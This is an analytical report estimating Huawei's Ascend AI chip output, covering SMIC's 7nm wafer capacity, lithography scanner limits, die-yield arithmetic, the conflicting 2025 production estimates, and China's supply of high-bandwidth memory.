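SMIC's revenue could be a better guide to its 7nm output if the company published its 7nm price. At an illustrative price of $8,000 per 7nm-class wafer, selling 60,000 a month would bring in $1.44 billion a quarter, or 45% of SMIC's revenue of $3.19 billion. Selling 20,000 would bring in 15%. SMIC earns an average of only about $2,270 per 12-inch-equivalent wafer, so if it sold 60,000 7nm-class wafers a month, its other wafers would have to be very cheap. This again suggests a figure below 60,000, though a lower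 7nm price would weaken the argument.

### How many scanners the wafers need

Lithography machines, or scanners, limit the number of wafers a factory can process. SMIC does not publish the figures needed to calculate this limit, so those used here are illustrative. Suppose one immersion scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time. It would then make about 115,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If every wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, one scanner can support about 2,300 wafers a month, and making 45,000 wafers a month would take 20 scanners.

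Less favourable inputs triple the number of scanners needed. At 120 wafers an hour, 60% running time and 70 exposures per wafer, one scanner supports about 740 wafers a month, so 45,000 wafers a month would require 61 scanners. SemiAnalysis's figure of 80,000 wafers a month for 2027 would require between 35 and 108 scanners, depending on the inputs.

China has more scanners than that. The pseudonymous specialist @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, cites an estimate of 350 advanced scanners in operation, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports over 300 ASML systems in the country. The national stock is large enough to support any of the estimates of SMIC's present capacity, but that capacity depends on how many of the scanners are on SMIC's advanced lines, which is not public.

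SMIC can expand 7nm production with DUV scanners it already owns, by installing machines from storage or moving them from older lines. However, moving them reduces output of other chips, and not every machine aligns successive exposures well enough for multipatterning. AI Futures Project leaves out these scanners when it argues that, without good enough domestic DUV machines, China can expand 7nm production only through imports that the Dutch government controls, but its argument holds in the long run.

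China could go on buying ASML's NXT:1980 series, an older model of immersion scanner. It can print lines as fine as those of newer models, which mainly align exposures more accurately and work faster. Patel and colleagues consider it fully capable of 7nm-class logic, and probably of denser chips if someone subsidises the low throughput and yield. They wrote in September 2025 that the rules still allowed these scanners into China and even into certain SMIC facilities.

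Chinese companies have also had time to stockpile equipment. The United States usually announces controls on a predictable schedule and often exempts Dutch and Japanese firms, whose governments impose their own controls about six months later or not at all. Patel and colleagues write that in the meantime, Chinese buyers can place rush orders for years' worth of equipment. SMIC built up considerable stocks this way. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC hold enough ASML DUV machines for three years of expansion.

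### The rules on sales and servicing

As of late November 2026, the Dutch licensing system still governs sales of immersion scanners to China, and ASML can still service the machines it has sold there. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could change both. The bill Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in April covered every immersion DUV scanner, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a narrower version by 36 votes to 8. The Vanguard USA reports that this version would have US agencies identify "key chokepoint" equipment and press allied countries to match American controls on exports and servicing. According to @lithos_graphein, the stricter Senate version is attached to the annual defence bill and would ban all sales of immersion scanners to China and end their servicing.

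IO+ reports that the Dutch government has rejected the bill because it would give allies 150 days to adopt American standards or face unilateral US enforcement. The Dutch prefer to decide case by case.

Losing ASML's servicing would threaten present output more than a sales ban, which would have little effect on a company with machines in storage. Without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+. An estimate of SMIC's capacity in 2027 or 2028 that starts from today's scanners therefore assumes that servicing continues.

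Chinese scanners could not make up the shortfall soon. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) relays a report that a state-backed Shanghai company will make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with some critical parts from Japan. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* compares the five with 130 a year from ASML. On the illustrative inputs above, five scanners would support between 3,700 and 11,500 advanced wafers a month if they worked as well as ASML's and SMIC got all of them, but CXMT and the Chinese foundry Hua Hong are also due to receive some.

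### Who gets the wafers

Huawei's Ascend AI chips have to share SMIC's advanced production lines with other chips. The company's latest phone processor uses the same N+3 process as the Ascend 950PR. In July 2026, Liang and Li counted 15 chipmakers that wanted SMIC's 7nm capacity. One of them is Cambricon, whose AI chips are popular with ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies.

Phone chips have had a commercial advantage because their smaller dies yield better. Patel and colleagues say this led SMIC to give Ascend a relatively low share of its advanced wafers, but they argue that the share could rise quickly. Oppo and Xiaomi get their phone processors from TSMC, so SMIC does not have to supply the whole Chinese phone market. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also obtained its data-centre processors and network switches from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave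 more of SMIC's wafers for AI chips.

SMIC's results are consistent with a move away from phones. Smartphones made up 21.5% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 14.3% a year later, according to 凤凰网. Total revenue rose by a third over the same period, so phone revenue fell by roughly a tenth. But the category includes cheap phone components from older production lines, which could account for the entire fall.

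Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 wafers a month gives a rough idea of how many Ascend received in 2025. That would be 16% of total capacity by SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000, but more than a third by Nikkei's. An analyst who takes total capacity from one source and Ascend's share from another can easily get Ascend's wafer supply wrong by a factor of two.

### The factories linked to Huawei

Huawei may not depend on SMIC indefinitely. The Financial Times report that TrendForce relayed in August 2025 described three factories dedicated to Huawei's AI chips. One was due to start production by the end of 2025 and the other two in 2026. At full capacity, the three together could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time of the report. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates these factories.

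SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's network of companies spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. SMIC's capital spending over the second and third quarters of 2026 came to $2.92 billion, according to figures in 世界新聞網's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*, a rate of just under $6 billion a year. This spending does not show directly how many 7nm wafers can be made, because Huawei also buys tools to copy them and its network makes products other than advanced logic.

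There is much less evidence of production. The Nikkei report in TrendForce describes one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, as aiming for chips more advanced than 10nm. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still called SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry. It therefore makes sense to leave the Huawei factories out of estimates for 2026, or to include them only as an upside case.

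Hua Hong is a second possible addition. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. That would be a small addition to 45,000 but a noticeable one to 20,000. Wafers started late in the year would not become chips until 2027.

### Are logic wafers scarce?

SemiAnalysis and much of the trade press disagree about whether SMIC's capacity limits Ascend production. Patel and colleagues forecast that memory would replace it as the limit by the end of 2025. By their estimates, Ascend would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce millions of dies, and a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity would be enough for just over a million. Epoch AI also treats memory as the limit in 2026.

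Liang and Li, on the other hand, see SMIC's 7nm-class capacity as the immediate constraint. heise online's *Chinese chips* had already reported a shortage of this capacity when the Ascend 910B was new. Buyers cannot get all the chips they want. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reports that the 910C had sold out by August 2026. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei could not meet demand because of limited production capacity, and raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing "tight component supply".

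The 910C and the 950DT both use HBM, so a shortage of that memory would also explain why one sold out and the other became more expensive. These reports fit SemiAnalysis's account as well as they fit a wafer shortage.

Much of the disagreement comes from the capacity estimates. If SMIC can make 45,000 advanced wafers a month, giving Ascend 20,000 leaves more than half for everyone else. If China has fewer than 20,000, the same allocation would use them all, leaving none for new phone processors. Nikkei's lower figure is therefore incompatible with SemiAnalysis's assumption that SMIC has plenty of wafers to spare.

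The Ascend 950PR has also changed the situation since SemiAnalysis made its forecast in September 2025. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading AI models, but the 950PR apparently uses such memory, and it makes up half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Wafers might limit production of these 750,000 chips. SemiAnalysis and the trade press could therefore both be right, since the SemiAnalysis view may hold for the 910C and the 950DT and the trade press view for the 950PR.

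### Telling installed capacity from usable output

SMIC reported that it used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026. The company calculates this figure by dividing the wafers it produced by its estimated capacity for the quarter. Because the figure covers all its factories, from the oldest lines to N+3, it would change little whether the 7nm lines were full or half empty. It also counts a finished wafer in full even if most of the dies on it are defective.

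SMIC could answer most of the question by publishing how many wafers it finishes on each process, but it has good reason not to while Washington is considering tighter controls. Researchers could instead use sales of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. A factory uses some for every exposure, so purchases of the grades made for immersion scanners would track the number of exposures and exclude idle machines. ASML's service engineers could also see how many exposures each scanner has made, but the company would be unlikely to share this.

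Outsiders can use prices and delivery times to test whether memory or SMIC's wafers are limiting supply. If memory is the only shortage, the 950DT should become scarce and expensive while the 950PR stays easy to buy. If SMIC's wafers are short, delivery times should lengthen for both, and for phone processors and Cambricon's chips too. The reported 60% price increase is for the 950DT alone, which is weak evidence that memory is the constraint.

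## From wafers to working chips: die size, yield and the dispute over 2025 output

A wafer of large AI dies produces far fewer working chips than a wafer of phone processors, so wafer capacity alone does not determine how many Ascend chips Huawei can get. Outsiders know the size of the Ascend dies fairly well, but they have to infer the yield from a model because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes it.

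### How yield depends on die size

The simplest model assumes that defects land at random across the wafer and that a single defect ruins a die. If there are D defects per square centimetre and a die covers A square centimetres, the average die has A × D defects. The yield Y is the share of dies that have none:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The term exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. In this model, doubling a die's area squares its yield, so if half the dies work at one area, a quarter work at twice that area and a sixteenth at four times that area.

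An analyst who knows the yield of one chip can work out the factory's defect density and use it to predict the yield of another chip made there. Epoch AI starts from Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die, which is near the maximum size, would have a yield of 12%. Because the 70% is assumed rather than measured, any Ascend yield derived from it is illustrative.

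The number of dies that fit on a wafer follows from a standard approximation, in which d is the wafer's diameter and A is now in square millimetres:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, which waste a larger share of the wafer when dies are large. The formula leaves out the narrow lanes where the saw cuts and the unusable rim of the wafer, so real counts are slightly lower.

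### A worked example

The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. On a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives about 80 sites for the larger die and 143 for the smaller one.

At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 18% of the 910C's dies work, which gives 14 working dies per wafer, enough for 7 chips. For the 950, 35% work, which gives 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips. The table repeats the calculation with half and twice as many defects. The chip counts are before packaging losses.

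| Defects per cm² | Phone die yield | 910C die yield | 910C chips per wafer | 950 die yield | 950 chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 84% | 42% | 17 | 59% | 43 |
| 0.26 | 70% | 18% | 7 | 35% | 25 |
| 0.52 | 49% | 3% | 1 | 12% | 9 |

Dividing the working dies by two assumes that the factory tests dies before pairing them. If it paired untested dies, both would work in only about 3% of 910Cs at the middle defect density.

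The 950 has 40% less logic silicon than the 910C, but a wafer produces 3.6 times as many 950s at the middle defect density and about seven times as many at the worse one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, because many 910C dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

The random-defect model probably underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several while others have none. A common refinement is Y = (1 + AD ÷ α)^−α, where a smaller α means more clustering. With α set to 2, and D adjusted so that the phone die still has a yield of 70%, the yields rise to 26% for the 910C's die and 41% for the 950's. Companies can also salvage some defective dies, because an AI chip repeats the same arithmetic unit many times. They can switch off a faulty unit and sell the chip as a slightly slower version.

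The manufacturing process, however, could lower the 950's yield. SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 on N+2 but the 950PR on the newer and more demanding N+3, so a defect density taken from N+2 may be too low for the 950.

### How many wafers the Ascend 950 needs

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, counting both the 950PR and the 950DT. If 80% of assembled packages work, Huawei has to assemble 1.34 million, which takes 2.68 million working dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, SMIC would need to process about 53,000 wafers over the year, or 4,400 a month.

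That is a tenth of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month, and a little over a fifth of Nikkei's upper limit of 20,000. The requirement falls to 2,600 wafers a month with half the defects and rises to 12,500 with twice as many. Supporting dies may add some demand, since a purported photograph of the 950PR appears to show separate input and output dies beside the two logic dies, but Huawei might have those made on an older process.

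Phone processors probably take more wafers than the 950. Chris McGuire, who worked on US technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, estimates in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that China makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year on its 7nm lines. If they were all the size of the Kirin 9020, a wafer would hold about 459 chips, of which 321 would work. Making 50 million a year would take 13,000 wafers a month.

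If Nikkei's figure is right, that leaves fewer than 7,000 wafers a month for all other 7nm-class chips. That would be enough for the 950 at the middle defect density, but would leave little for Cambricon and other designers. At the worse defect density, the phones would need 18,500 wafers and the 950s another 12,500, far more than Nikkei's total. If SemiAnalysis's 45,000 is right, SMIC could make both even at the worse defect density. A poor yield would therefore create a shortage of logic dies in 2026 only if SMIC's capacity is also near the low end of the estimates.

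The same arithmetic points to a likely slip in SemiAnalysis's report on Huawei. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million 910C dies, so SMIC could not make 2 million a month even if every die worked. At a yield of 18%, it would make about 280,000 working dies a month. The same wafers have room for 2.9 million of the smaller 950 dies, of which about 1 million would work, so monthly output reaches the millions only for the smaller die and only before yield losses.

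The intended unit may have been millions per year, since 280,000 a month comes to 3.4 million a year. That would be enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs after packaging losses. Reading the figure as millions per month would overstate Huawei's potential output roughly tenfold.

### Published yields for Ascend dies

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis consider SMIC's 7nm-class yields poor and attribute this to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. Their September 2025 forecast assumes lower yields than those of TSMC, Intel or Samsung, and they call their assumptions about both the starting yield and its rate of improvement conservative.

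They claim that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce over a million Ascend dies. If they mean a million a year, 9% of 45,000 wafers a month would be enough at a yield of 26%. The same share of 60,000 wafers a month, their forecast for 2026, would require a yield of 19%. A smaller share of capacity would require a higher yield.

McGuire gave two sets of yield figures in the ChinaTalk interview, shortly after Huawei published its chip roadmap in September 2025. The first was a fabrication yield of 30% and a packaging yield of 75%, which he called generous. The second, a low case, was 10% and 50%, and he said that the 10% "could be right". He used both sets as assumptions rather than measurements, to work out how many wafers Huawei would need to match Nvidia in 2027. He wanted to show that the number was impossibly large even with the generous yields.

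McGuire also did not say which die he meant. If his 10% to 30% applies to the 910C's 665 mm² die, it implies 0.35 to 0.18 defects per square centimetre, a range that includes the 0.26 from Epoch AI's phone chip. If it applies to a 400 mm² die, it implies 0.58 to 0.30, and Epoch AI's assumption is more optimistic than even his 30% figure.

All of these yield estimates are indirect. Epoch AI extrapolates from an assumed phone yield, McGuire chose round numbers for an argument, and SemiAnalysis's forecast depends on its judgement of how quickly SMIC will improve. The estimates are compatible with a yield of around 20% for the 910C's die in 2025, but also with one of around 10% or 30%.

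Because the yield is so low, raising it from 18% to 25% would give Huawei about 40% more dies from the same wafers. Packaging losses are separate, and each failure wastes more than a defective die does, because a failed 910C package contains two working dies and eight stacks of memory.

### The competing figures for 2025

On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified before a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's earlier figure of 200,000 AI chips was the government's formal estimate, and whether it covered Huawei or all of China.

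Kessler replied that "Huawei's Ascend chip production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. Another member of the subcommittee, Ami Bera, called the figure surprisingly small. Kessler warned against taking much comfort from the number because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

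Three months later, Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 chips were 910Bs, an older model with one logic die. 910Cs account for 653,000 of the 2025 total. Since the article appeared in September, its 2025 figure is partly a forecast. They call the reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

Other figures fall between the two. McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations article, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips.

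| Origin | Ascend chips in 2025 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | Huawei's "production capacity" |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | Planned production |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Shipments, including chips with TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Production, including chips with foreign parts |

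The close match between the last two figures only weakly confirms them, because Epoch AI borrows other inputs from SemiAnalysis and both start from the same stockpile of foreign memory. McGuire uses 400,000 as his main assumption and treats 800,000, double the highest public estimate he knew of, as a very aggressive scenario. Epoch AI's main estimate is about as high as that scenario.

McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but the September report gives 805,000. The report uses a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, for the number of 910Cs that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026, so he may have attached the figure to the wrong year.

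### The dies from TSMC

Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC for its logic dies in 2025. Freifeld of Reuters recounts that TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B in October 2024 and found a die from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, the intermediary whose chip matched the one in the 910B. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by then, enough to last until about mid-2026. Huawei could use the same die in the 910B and the 910C.

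The 2.9 million figure seems more likely to count only working dies than to include all the defective ones, based on a rough check against Epoch AI's figure of roughly $500 million for the wafers. At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, Huawei would have bought 50,000 wafers with 4 million die sites, and 2.9 million working dies would mean a yield of about 72%. That is high for such a large die, but TSMC's 7nm process was mature. If the 2.9 million included every defective die, Huawei would have bought only about 36,000 wafers, at almost $14,000 each. A different wafer price would change the result.

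If the dies did work, they could have supplied every chip in SemiAnalysis's shipment figures for both years. In 2025, the 653,000 910Cs needed two dies each. If the other 152,000 chips were 910Bs, with one die each, the year's chips contained 1.46 million dies, and making them would have taken 1.82 million at an 80% packaging yield. If just over half of the 507,000 chips in 2024 were 910Bs and the rest were 910Cs, they would have taken about 0.95 million dies at the same yield. The two-year total is 2.77 million, slightly less than the stockpile.

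This does not prove that SMIC made no Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues believe that the 2025 shipments included dies from both companies.

The stockpile could reconcile the Commerce Department's figure with the others. If Kessler meant chips that Huawei could make with dies from SMIC, SMIC would have supplied the dies for up to 200,000 chips in 2025, and the remaining 600,000 would have used stockpiled TSMC dies. That would have taken about 1.3 million of the TSMC dies, less than half of them. The word "capacity" supports this reading, because a stockpile of finished dies is not usually called capacity. The illegal TSMC supply was also public knowledge by the time of the hearing.

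But Kessler did not say he was excluding TSMC's dies. A chip that Huawei assembles in China from foreign dies is still part of its production in the ordinary sense, and his remark about where the chips would be delivered fits finished products better than factory capacity. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the figure as the number of Ascend chips Huawei would be able to make. The reconciliation may be right, and it explains most of the numbers, but it depends on how Kessler's short answer is interpreted.

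Huawei's later claims do not settle the matter. The company said in September 2026 that customers had deployed over 1,000 Ascend 910C "super-nodes", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei's main super-node, the CloudMatrix 384, holds 384 chips. If all the super-nodes are that size, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. That is well above 200,000, but the total covers most of 2026 as well as 2025, and the chips could contain TSMC dies.

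### How much did SMIC make?

The TSMC stockpile can explain why Huawei shipped four times as many chips as the Commerce Department thought it could make, but the two sides still disagree about SMIC's output. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" in 2025, but thought a memory shortage would leave many of those dies unused.

Taken literally, that claim means enough dies for 1.5 million chips, or about 2.5 million dies, since each 910C needs two. But according to the same article, Huawei would have produced only 1.175 million chips in 2025 if it had had enough memory for all its logic dies. McGuire reads the claim as 1.5 million dies, which would make about a million chips at most. His reading fits the lower total better.

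These claims can be compared using Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 SMIC wafers a month for Ascend, or 84,000 a year. Those wafers have room for 6.7 million of the larger dies. The table shows the yield each claim would require, and the yield of a 137 mm² phone die at the same defect density. The Commerce Department's figure is converted to dies by assuming that all the chips were 910Cs and that 80% of packages worked.

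| Claim about SMIC in 2025 | Working dies | Ascend die yield required | Equivalent phone die yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, if it excludes TSMC dies | 0.5 million | 7% | 59% |
| SemiAnalysis, read as dies | 1.5 million | 22% | 73% |
| SemiAnalysis, read as chips | 2.5 million | 37% | 82% |

All of these are possible. The middle row is closest to the 18% yield that follows from Epoch AI's yield for phone chips, which would give about 1.2 million dies, enough for 480,000 910Cs after packaging losses. Real deliveries would have been lower because some chips finished in 2025 came from wafers that SMIC started in 2024, when it probably had less capacity. The Commerce Department could have assumed fewer wafers instead of a lower yield. At an 18% yield, 200,000 910Cs require only about 2,900 wafers a month.

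The fivefold difference between the first and last rows corresponds to phone die yields of 59% and 82%. An outsider could not tell which of these yields was right just from knowing that Huawei's phone chips were on sale in large numbers.

McGuire sees Huawei's roadmap as evidence that SMIC's output is low. The 950 has less peak processing power than the 910C. He thinks this could mean that SMIC struggles to make advanced AI chips and that TSMC made most or even all of the 910B and 910C dies. The House Select Committee on China (2025) went further in a December letter to Lutnick. It cited the teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C, and doubted that China could make the chip at scale "or even at all".

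But the teardown cannot show how many other 910Cs contained SMIC dies. The move to smaller dies is also ambiguous, because at a yield of 18%, SMIC could make the 910C's die in useful numbers and Huawei would still get 3.6 times as many chips per wafer by switching to the 950. The roadmap suggests only that making the larger die at SMIC was uneconomical, not that it was impossible.

The dispute changes how fast domestic production appears to be growing. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's total rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, a little less than double. But if SMIC supplied the dies for only 200,000 chips in 2025, it has to supply dies for more than five times as many in 2026 to make the 1.07 million 950s alone. Much of that increase would come from the 950's smaller dies. At the middle defect density, the 2,900 wafers a month that make 200,000 910Cs a year could make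 about 710,000 950s, so SMIC would need only about 50% more wafers to reach 1.07 million.

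## Memory as the limit on output

Huawei can sell an Ascend die only after packaging it with memory. In 2024 and 2025 that memory was mostly South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies had stockpiled before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of the stockpile in 2026. Forecasts of how much HBM Chinese factories could make that year range from under 2 million stacks to about 7 million.

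### Why a chip needs fast memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). The Ascend 950DT can read 4,000 GB a second, so reading all the parameters takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about two operations per parameter, takes only 0.14 milliseconds at 1 PFLOPS. With a single user, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

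Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token of every user's answer. In this example, about 125 simultaneous users would keep the arithmetic units busy. But the chip also stores intermediate results for each conversation and must reread them for every token, so it needs memory that is large and fast. HBM now accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula's *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

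HBM is fast because it has many connections to the logic die. A stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, or about 1,200 GB a second in total. LPDDR5X, the memory used in phones, is slightly faster per connection but has far fewer connections.

Each Ascend 910C needs eight memory stacks and each 950DT needs four. When memory is scarcer than dies, Huawei can store the leftover dies until it gets more memory. A comparison of die and memory supply therefore has to cover several years, and it is valid only for dies and memory that can be used together.

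### The stockpile

Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that reached China. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these directly, including 7 million in December 2024, after the US announced its controls but before companies had to comply. The rush was possible because officials and the press had signalled the controls for months. Samsung also had HBM to sell because it had failed to win Western AI chip designers as customers.

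If every package works, 13 million memory stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, the figure Patel and colleagues give. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, the same stacks would be enough for 1.3 million.

Reuters had found evidence of stockpiling before the controls existed. Investor.bg's *Китайски компании трупат запаси от чипове на Samsung* (2024) cites Reuters sources who said that Huawei, Baidu and others had been buying more HBM since the start of 2024. One source said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, an older generation that Huawei used in its Ascend chips. These accounts confirm that Chinese companies were building a stockpile but don't show how large it became. Grunewald and Akula also give a figure of 13 million stacks, but they attribute all of them to Samsung and may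 be drawing on SemiAnalysis's count.

The stockpile was roughly the right size for the logic dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC. The older 910B has one die and four stacks, and the 910C has two dies and eight stacks, so at four stacks per die, the 2.9 million TSMC dies would need 11.6 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. Unless Huawei had other HBM, that was not quite enough for the TSMC dies, let alone any that SMIC made. This supports SemiAnalysis's view that memory limited Ascend output in 2025.

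Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile was left for 2026 by subtracting what Huawei had already used:

1. Huawei starts with 10.4 million stacks.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it makes about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. At an 80% packaging yield, making them uses up 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs.

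The result is sensitive to its inputs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, 1.5 million stacks would remain, enough for 150,000 chips. At 90%, the remaining stacks would be enough for 410,000.

### How much HBM can China make?

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has plenty of wafer capacity. It runs three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM because the factory has to stack the dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. With eight layers, 66% of stacks work if each layer has a 95% chance of working, but only 27% work if that chance falls to 85%.

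Forecasts for 2026 differ widely. The stack count in the Epoch AI row follows from Epoch AI's chip estimate and its assumptions about packaging yield and Huawei's share of the supply.

| Forecast | Chinese HBM stacks in 2026 | Chips they would support | Packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | About 100% |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | About 7 million | About 600,000 with eight stacks each | 70% |
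| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 1.6 million | 240,000 950DTs with four stacks each, counting only Huawei's share | 80% |

The first two forecasts are further apart than they appear from their chip counts, because Patel and colleagues assume no packaging losses. At a 70% packaging yield, their 2 million memory stacks would be enough for 175,000 910Cs, less than a third of Grunewald and Akula's figure.

Grunewald and Akula refer to 7 million "dies", but their arithmetic works only if they mean stacks. Seven million dies would make 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips at the yield they use. They call their estimate highly uncertain.

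Timing assumptions could explain much of the gap between Epoch AI's estimate and Grunewald and Akula's. Epoch AI treats CXMT's capacity as a year-end figure and assumes a five-month production lag. Without these two assumptions, its estimate would be four times as high, equivalent to about 6.2 million stacks.

Reports from late 2026 support the low end. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October, puts CXMT's yield on HBM3E at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production could start in 2027.

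CXMT has also supplied Huawei with samples of the older HBM3, and Epoch AI's estimate may depend on that generation. But as of 25 November 2026, Tom's Hardware was still reporting that no Chinese manufacturer could produce HBM in volume. It found no confirmed output from XMC, the smaller supplier that Epoch AI includes. Huawei designs its own HBM and does not say who makes it, so outsiders may have missed some production. If they haven't, even 1.6 million stacks looks too high for 2026.

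CXMT also has a commercial reason to shift production to HBM slowly. Memory prices have soared, and its main business, ordinary DRAM, had a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026. Every wafer it moves to HBM, at a 25% yield, is one it could have used to make ordinary DRAM at a large profit.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It estimates each source of memory separately and assigns each source to a chip that can use it.

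| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's shipping plans. Epoch AI checks only that CXMT made enough suitable memory for hundreds of thousands of them, so half the total is a company target rather than an estimate of what the supply chain can deliver. Epoch AI points out that the total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this confirms little because both figures depend on Huawei's plans.

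The 910C figure combines the 280,000 chips that use the remaining HBM stockpile with 150,000 that depend on smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled HBM went into 910Cs in 2025, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. Huawei cannot use the stockpiled memory in the 950DT because each stack holds only 16 GB, and the 950DT needs a faster generation of HBM with at least 24 GB per stack.

The domestic HBM estimate assumes that Huawei ships a 950DT with 96 GB of memory instead of the 144 GB version it has advertised. Huawei lists both versions at the same bandwidth, which suggests that the smaller one has four shorter stacks instead of three full-sized ones. Shorter stacks are easier for CXMT to make.

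Epoch AI advises readers to treat its speculative smuggling estimate as a scenario. At its assumed price of $15 per GB, the memory for the 80,000 950DTs corresponds to roughly $180 million of unusual revenue at the two distributors it tracks.

The assumed price of $15 per GB is one weak point in the estimate. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen within a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the earlier price, but $4,000 is about $167 per GB. If the distributors had received that much, the same revenue would have paid for only about 7,000 chips' worth of memory. They probably received much less, since the broker's price includes other sellers' profits. The estimate could instead be too low, because it omits any HBM that reached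 China through other companies.

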